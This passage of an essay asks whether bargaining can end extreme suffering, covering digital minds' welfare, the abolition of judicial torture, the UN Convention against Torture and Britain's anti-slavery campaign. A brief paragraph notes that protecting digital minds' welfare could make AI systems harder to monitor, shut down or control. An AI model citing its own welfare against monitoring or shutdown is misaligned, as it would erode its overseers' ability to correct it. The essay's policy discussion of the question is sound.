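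Proxies are less willing to pay when they are unsure whether something can suffer. Suppose that the minority in the earlier example would pay up to 8 units to end a process it knew to be painful, but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the software feels anything. It should then pay at most 1.6, which is less than the 1.8 needed to replace the process. The bargain fails unless the minority puts the chance at 22.5 per cent or more. Proxies who overestimate the chance could spend everything on software that feels nothing, and have nothing left for animals.

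The public may show too little concern for digital minds. Participants expected that ten years after the first digital mind is created, about 60 per cent of people would believe such minds exist, but that the public would greatly underestimate how much those minds could gain or suffer. They expected moderate support for basic protection from harm and little for full civil rights.

Protecting digital minds might also conflict with keeping AI safe. Some participants worried that monitoring a system or shutting it down could harm it, and that rules protecting its welfare could make it harder to control. People who fear dangerous AI would then give up some safety by agreeing to such rules, even if they wished the system well.

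### Can digital minds speak for themselves?

Unlike chickens, digital minds might be able to ask for what they want. Participants gave an 88 per cent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would regularly claim to have good or bad experiences, and an 80 per cent chance that they would demand legal protection.

But the makers of digital minds could influence what those minds say. Current training methods often discourage AI systems from claiming to be conscious, and companies that fear regulation have a reason to keep doing so. Other systems may claim feelings they don't have because their training data contains similar statements, or because customers like companions that seem conscious. The median participant expected 14 per cent of socially interactive AI systems to falsely claim to have experiences, and 11.5 per cent of digital minds to deny experiences they do have.

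Forethought adds that people could design digital minds that never complain, or even ones that truly enjoy serving. A mind that suffers but can't say so would be a much worse outcome for preventing extreme suffering than one that enjoys serving. It would depend on a proxy as much as a chicken does, and its behaviour might give the proxy even less evidence of its suffering.

AI companies could themselves act as proxies for digital minds. When Caviola and Saad wrote their report, Anthropic was the only leading AI company they knew of that had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might arise from current development. It had assessed one model's welfare and started a research programme on the subject. Later in 2025, it gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations and promised to preserve its publicly released models after retiring them. It gave up little by taking these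 steps. A company that acts as proxy for models it owns decides how much of its own profit to give up for them, and no separate party can bargain for more.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for artificial intelligence and animals, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Without that status, even an AI system that could negotiate would have nothing of its own to offer and no way to enforce a promise.

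Such laws have reasonable motives, since a company might otherwise try to blame its software for harm the company caused. They also don't rule out protection from cruelty. A dog isn't a legal person, but torturing one is a crime in every American state. Digital minds could get similar protection if enough powerful people wanted it, though a court would need some way to tell whether a program was in pain.

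Caviola and Saad also asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, and participants leaned slightly in favour. But nobody can yet reliably test whether a system has experiences, so a cautious moratorium would have to cover systems that only might have them. Companies would then have to give up useful products that may feel nothing.

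## What do the bans on torture show?

People have already outlawed some cruelties that they once relied on. European governments abolished torture in criminal trials, and most of the world's states have since promised never to use torture. Britain gave up slavery and spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave trades. If bargaining can rule out extreme suffering with as little sacrifice as the argument claims, such agreements should be easy to reach and keep.

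### Torture as a method of proof

For about five centuries, courts in much of continental Europe tortured suspects under written rules. Before that, they had often settled hard cases by ordeal. A suspect might carry a hot iron, and people took the way the burn healed as God's verdict. In 1215 a church council forbade priests to take part in ordeals, so courts needed another source of certainty. They came to require a confession or two eyewitnesses before convicting anyone of a serious crime.

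Murders rarely had two eyewitnesses, so judges depended on confessions. A judge who had strong evidence that fell short of the standard, such as one good eyewitness, could order torture. A suspect who confessed then had to repeat the confession in court. If he took it back without convincing evidence, the judge could order more torture. *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (2012), an online extract from an article by the legal historian John Langbein, explains that medieval lawyers saw this as a normal part of an investigation, not as a punishment or official misconduct.

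English juries could convict on any evidence that persuaded them, so English courts did not routinely need torture. The royal council did order it in some cases in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. Elsewhere, abolition took more than a hundred years.

| State | Abolition of judicial torture |
|---|---|
| Scotland | 1708 |
| Prussia | 1740 with exceptions, 1754 completely |
| Sweden | 1772 |
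| Austria | 1777 |
| France | 1780 and 1788 |
| Tuscany | 1786 |
| Russia | 1801 |
| Bavaria | 1806 |
| Spain | 1812 |
| Hanover | 1822 |

Some of these dates are approximate. German History in Documents and Images dates Austria's abolition of torture to 1777, eight years after Empress Maria Theresa issued a criminal code with detailed engravings showing how to torture a suspect. But according to *Torture and execution*, an account of Habsburg justice, the ban entered the penal code only under her son Joseph II.

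Prussia and France both abolished torture in stages. Frederick II of Prussia stopped most of it within days of becoming king in 1740, but kept it for treason, mass murder and crimes with many accomplices. France first stopped torturing suspects to make them confess, and eight years later stopped torturing condemned prisoners to make them name their accomplices. Both governments kept the uses they valued most for longest, as a party to a bargain would, but they eventually gave those up too without having to be compensated.

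These bans covered only one kind of agony. France, for example, went on breaking criminals on the wheel until the Revolution.

### Did judges stop needing torture, or start minding it?

The traditional explanation is that Enlightenment writers brought about the bans. In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese reformer Cesare Beccaria argued that torture acquits guilty people who are strong and convicts innocent people who are weak. Voltaire took up the case of Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant in Toulouse. In 1762 the city's authorities had tortured Calas and broken him on the wheel for murdering his son, a crime he almost certainly did not commit.

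Langbein (1977), in *Torture and the Law of Proof*, dismissed this account as a fairy tale. He argued that courts had stopped needing torture long before the philosophers attacked it. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, states began to sentence criminals to prison, forced labour or the galleys. The old standard of proof applied only to sentences of death or mutilation, so a judge who was sure of a suspect's guilt but had no confession could now impose one of the new punishments. University of Oregon's *Judicial Torture in Eighteenth-Century Europe* also notes that judicial torture was declining long before the French king abolished it.

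The historian Lynn Hunt puts more weight on feeling. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she argues that eighteenth-century readers learned to sympathise with people unlike themselves, partly through novels told in letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, whose heroine is a servant. She argues that they also came to believe that each person's body was their own and that nobody else had a right to violate it. The novels' influence is hard to test, since people may have enjoyed them because they had already become more sympathetic.

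Neither explanation fits the dates well. Judges could impose the lighter sentences for a century or more before most states abolished torture, so convenience alone doesn't explain the timing of abolition. Prison sentences also didn't replace the torture of condemned prisoners in France, because the court had already convicted them and was torturing them to get other people's names. But Frederick acted 24 years before Beccaria's book appeared and a few months before *Pamela*.

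A combination of the two is more plausible. Judges and ministers read the same books as everyone else, and they were free to act on their feelings because their courts no longer relied on torture. In Austria, the jurist Joseph von Sonnenfels helped persuade the government to abolish torture, though it had only recently published the procedure for it.

If Langbein is mostly right, the history supports the premise that people give up cruelty when they have a good substitute. But rulers introduced the substitute for other reasons, such as a shortage of oarsmen, and more than a century passed before states banned torture. His explanation also suggests that states will go back to torture when they think they need it. France did so in the 1950s, when its army tortured prisoners on a large scale during Algeria's war of independence.

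If Hunt is mostly right, a ban might survive even when it becomes inconvenient, because people have come to care about the victims. This concern would help a bargain by making more people willing to contribute, but one party cannot get it from another by trading.

### A promise without exceptions

The United Nations adopted its Convention against Torture in 1984, and it came into force in 1987. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain, intentionally inflicted for a purpose such as getting information, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. The definition covers only pain that a public official inflicts, orders or at least acquiesces in. It also excludes pain that results only from lawful punishments, and some governments have cited this exclusion to defend flogging.

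The Convention covers only a small part of extreme suffering. It does not apply to animals, to most cruelty between private people, or to agony that is a by-product of something else. But within those limits its ban is absolute, so governments have in effect declared freedom from torture a sacred value. No war, emergency or order from a superior can justify torture, and a government may not torture a prisoner even in the hope of saving lives.

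The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 176 parties to the Convention as of 30 April 2026. They include democracies, monarchies and one-party states, which agree on little else. On paper, this is the consensus against cruelty that the argument predicts, and it leaves no last 1 per cent.

Enforcement is much weaker than the promise. Members must make torture a crime, investigate allegations and compensate victims. They must also report to a committee of experts every four years, according to the Convention against Torture Initiative. The committee can criticise them but not punish them. Creamer and Simmons found that whether a government submits its reports depends heavily on what its neighbours do, its commitment to human rights and its administrative capacity. More democratic governments, especially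 new democracies, tend to send better reports, so the committee probably learns least from the governments with the most torture to hide.

Governments can choose to accept closer supervision by letting other states or individual victims complain to the committee, or by joining an additional treaty that provides for prison visits. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that this treaty had 96 parties after Bangladesh and Colombia joined, many fewer than the Convention has.

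National courts have more power than the committee. If a suspected torturer enters a member country, it must either extradite him or refer his case to its own prosecutors. In 1999, Britain's highest court relied on the Convention when it ruled that Pinochet could be extradited, though only for torture committed after Britain had made torture a crime wherever it took place.

### Do countries that join torture less?

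*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the human rights records of 166 countries. For torture, Hathaway's team read the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1985 to 1998 and scored each country from 1, for little or no torture, to 5, for widespread torture. A second researcher rescored a fifth of the data as a check. The table shows average scores, and lower scores mean less torture.

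| Comparison | Joined or accepted | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention, all countries | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| The Convention, full democracies only | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Complaints by other states | 2.06 | 2.85 |

Countries that joined the Convention tortured almost as much as countries that did not. In *Two Cheers for International Law*, Hathaway later named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey as members with well-documented records of horrific abuse. Members that also let other states file complaints against them tortured much less, presumably because governments with little to hide were more willing to allow such complaints.

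When Hathaway then allowed for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, the advantage of the countries that accepted complaints disappeared. Members of the Convention did no better than she would otherwise have expected, and in some versions of the analysis they did significantly worse. Full democracies that had joined also did worse than expected.

She does not conclude that the Convention causes torture. Governments with bad records may have more reason to join, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. But she suggests that joining can relieve the pressure on a government to change. The government gets credit for taking a position, and because nobody enforces the treaty much, it can carry on as before.

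James Vreeland proposed another reason in 2008. Where a dictator allows no other parties, most people are too frightened to challenge him, so his police have fewer opponents to torture. Where he tolerates some opposition, more people test the limits and the police torture more of them. The opposition also pushes for concessions, and joining the Convention is an easy one for the dictator to make. Vreeland compared dictatorships and found that those with several parties were more likely both to torture and to join. The opposition in these countries does seem to have bargained with the dictator, but it got him to sign the Convention without getting him to stop the torture.

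Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the scores were misleading because monitors had become stricter. Suppose a country's police torture 100 prisoners in both 1985 and 2005, but monitors discover 20 cases in 1985 and 60 in 2005. The reports will suggest that torture has tripled. Fariss built a statistical model that let the standard of the annual reports change over time, and used records of mass killings, which researchers correct as new evidence emerges, as a baseline. In his estimates, governments have treated people better since the 1980s, and countries that joined the Convention have better records than those that did not.

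In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that the improvement depended on the records of mass killings. Massacres may have become rarer without any change in how police treat prisoners. Even if Fariss is right about the trend, his result doesn't show that the Convention caused it, because governments that treat prisoners well may be more willing to join.

The Convention's effect probably varies from country to country. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, report growing evidence that human rights treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies and in countries with strong activist groups, and may do nothing about the worst abusers. Independent courts affect both whether a government joins and how it behaves afterwards, because the government knows that judges might enforce the treaty against it. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions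 and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, therefore analyse joining and complying as a single choice.

The Convention's effect may also depend on how secure a ruler is. It seems to have reduced repression under secure leaders and to have had no effect under insecure ones. Leaders who expect to stay in office for years have reason to worry about lawsuits, while those who may soon fall worry more about protesters. Insecure dictators would need to be offered the most to give up terror, and they are also the least likely to keep a promise they made for nothing in return.

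*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, looks beyond treaties and covers 16 countries over 30 years. How the police treated people in the first hours and days after arrest mattered most. Torture was less common where the police held people only in official places, told their families, and let them see a lawyer and a doctor. Following these rules did much more good than having them in law. The safeguards cost little money, but police who rely on confessions have to learn another way to solve crimes, much as judges did in the seventeenth century.

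### Torture that leaves no marks

Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that when journalists, courts and human rights groups watch the police, those who still want to torture choose techniques that leave no lasting marks. They use electric shocks, water, forced standing, loud noise or sleep deprivation instead of whips and hot irons. Rejali traces many of these methods to democracies, including Britain, France and the United States, where officials had to worry about publicity earlier than dictators did. The methods spread as international monitoring grew in the late twentieth century.

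Torture that leaves no scars can still be agonising, and it may be harder for the victim to get help because a judge can't see any injuries that confirm the story. Yonatan Lupu found in 2013 that a related treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, led governments to respect freedoms such as speech and religion more, but not to torture or kill less. He thinks this is because torture and killing are harder to prove in court than something like the banning of a newspaper, which can produce the order that closed it. A tortured prisoner may have only his word against the guards'.

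Governments have also argued about what the word "torture" covers. In 1971, British interrogators in Northern Ireland hooded prisoners, made them stand against a wall for hours, subjected them to constant noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1978 that this was inhuman and degrading treatment but not torture. In 2002, eight years after the United States joined the Convention, its Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The government later withdrew that advice.

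Hidden torture also makes the statistics harder to interpret. As Fariss argued, stricter monitoring makes governments look worse over time. Better concealment has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A bargain over suffering would face the same difficulty. If one side makes concessions in return for an absence of scars, the other can keep inflicting pain in ways that leave none. To detect this, inspectors would need to enter police stations without warning and talk to prisoners alone, and allowing that is a larger concession than signing a ban.

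### Paying the slave owners

Britain abolished slavery in 1833 by buying out the owners. Parliament paid them £20 million, about £25 for each person freed. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that the sum shocked a Parliament anxious to save money. The national debt was already £800 million, about 225 per cent of a year's national income, and officials expected to need a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years. These figures imply that the payment equalled between 5 and 6 per cent of a year's national income.

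The owners got their money largely because the wealthy men who dominated Parliament feared any precedent for taking property without payment. The owners had little bargaining power of their own. By 1833, only 12 to 19 members of the House of Commons could be counted on to defend the planters and the merchants who traded with them. Public opinion was overwhelmingly against them, and campaigners sent in more than 5,000 petitions that spring, with nearly 1.5 million signatures. Most British abolitionists objected to compensation on principle, as the Americans did, and working-class radicals didn't want their taxes to go to rich planters. Bystanders with similar interests can thus increase what a group is paid for a concession, even when that group is weak.

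Most of the freed people still owed their masters unpaid work, which the law called "apprenticeship". It was to last up to seven years, on the theory that they needed preparation for freedom. Their masters treated them no better than before. Campaigners complained that the country had paid £20 million and that slavery continued, and a new wave of petitions forced the government to end apprenticeship in 1838. The public had paid the owners in full before they gave up this unpaid labour, and it took another five years of political pressure to make them do so.

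### Sixty years against the slave trade

Stopping the slave trade took far more than freeing the slaves in British colonies. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, when its ships were carrying about half of the slaves shipped across the Atlantic. Kaufmann and Pape call its later campaign to stop other countries' trade the most expensive moral campaign abroad in modern history. They estimate that the campaign lasted until 1867, killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and reduced national income by an average of 1.78 per cent a year.

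| Loss to Britain | Average share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade and goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods supplied to slave traders. Either way, Britain spent only about 0.14 per cent a year on the owners and on enforcement. The rest of the total was business that Britain gave up or lost to competitors, including the profits of the slave trade. The true loss was smaller if merchants found other good uses for their ships and money.

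People sometimes confuse the two kinds of loss. Lester quotes a campaigner for a memorial to the navy's West Africa Squadron, who claimed that the squadron alone cost 2 per cent of national income at its height in the 1840s. That is 40 times Kaufmann and Pape's average for the navy, diplomacy and courts together, and close to their figure for the whole campaign.

Ending the slave trade cost less than 2 per cent of national income. Someone who favours the bargain could call that a small price, but hardly any country has since paid as much to help foreigners. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996, and that even Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 per cent.

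For decades, the British also got little for their money. Ships took an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850, compared with 771,000 who arrived in the 1790s. Slave traders avoided British patrols by flying the flag of a country that didn't allow Britain to search its ships. Governments signed treaties against the trade but resisted the searches that would have made the treaties effective. Britain tried paying governments to end the trade. Spain received £400,000 under an 1817 treaty and promised to end its slave trade, but its colony Cuba went on importing slaves until 1867.

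Force worked better. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned some of them. Brazil began to enforce its own ban within months. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives more credit to treaties and international courts, and rejects the view that industrial capitalism would have ended the trade anyway. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* is more sceptical of the campaign as a model, and argues for using force sparingly. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the reduction in the trade to direct British efforts.

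Historians agree that Britain gained almost nothing material from its patrols against the slave trade, but disagree about how far principle explains why it continued them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on parliamentary votes about ending the patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly because they morally opposed the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape agree that the activists were sincere, but think they won because of their position in British politics.

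The core of the movement was Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of the sins for which God might punish the nation. They made up about a fifth of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. Between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in a national election, so either could lose power by offending these Protestants. In 1841 a government fell partly because it proposed to let in cheap sugar grown by slaves.

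The activists also had little to trade. They would not compromise on slavery, and they were too divided on other questions to promise anyone their votes in return. Politicians from both parties still courted them, because association with a popular moral cause made a government look respectable. This is more encouraging for suffering reducers than the earlier examples, where a minority has to give up half its resources. A committed minority can gain a lot without giving anything up if its rivals need its support. But it has to hold the balance of power, and the American abolitionists, who faced much richer and more powerful slaveholders, never did.

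The British public's willingness to pay also had limits. Taxes that favoured sugar from British colonies, where workers were now free, raised consumers' bills by more than £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then voted to phase out this tax advantage. Sugar production and the demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s slave ships were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. People in Britain were buying sugar from Brazil and Cuba while the navy had about 30 ships off the West African coast trying to stop the slave trade.
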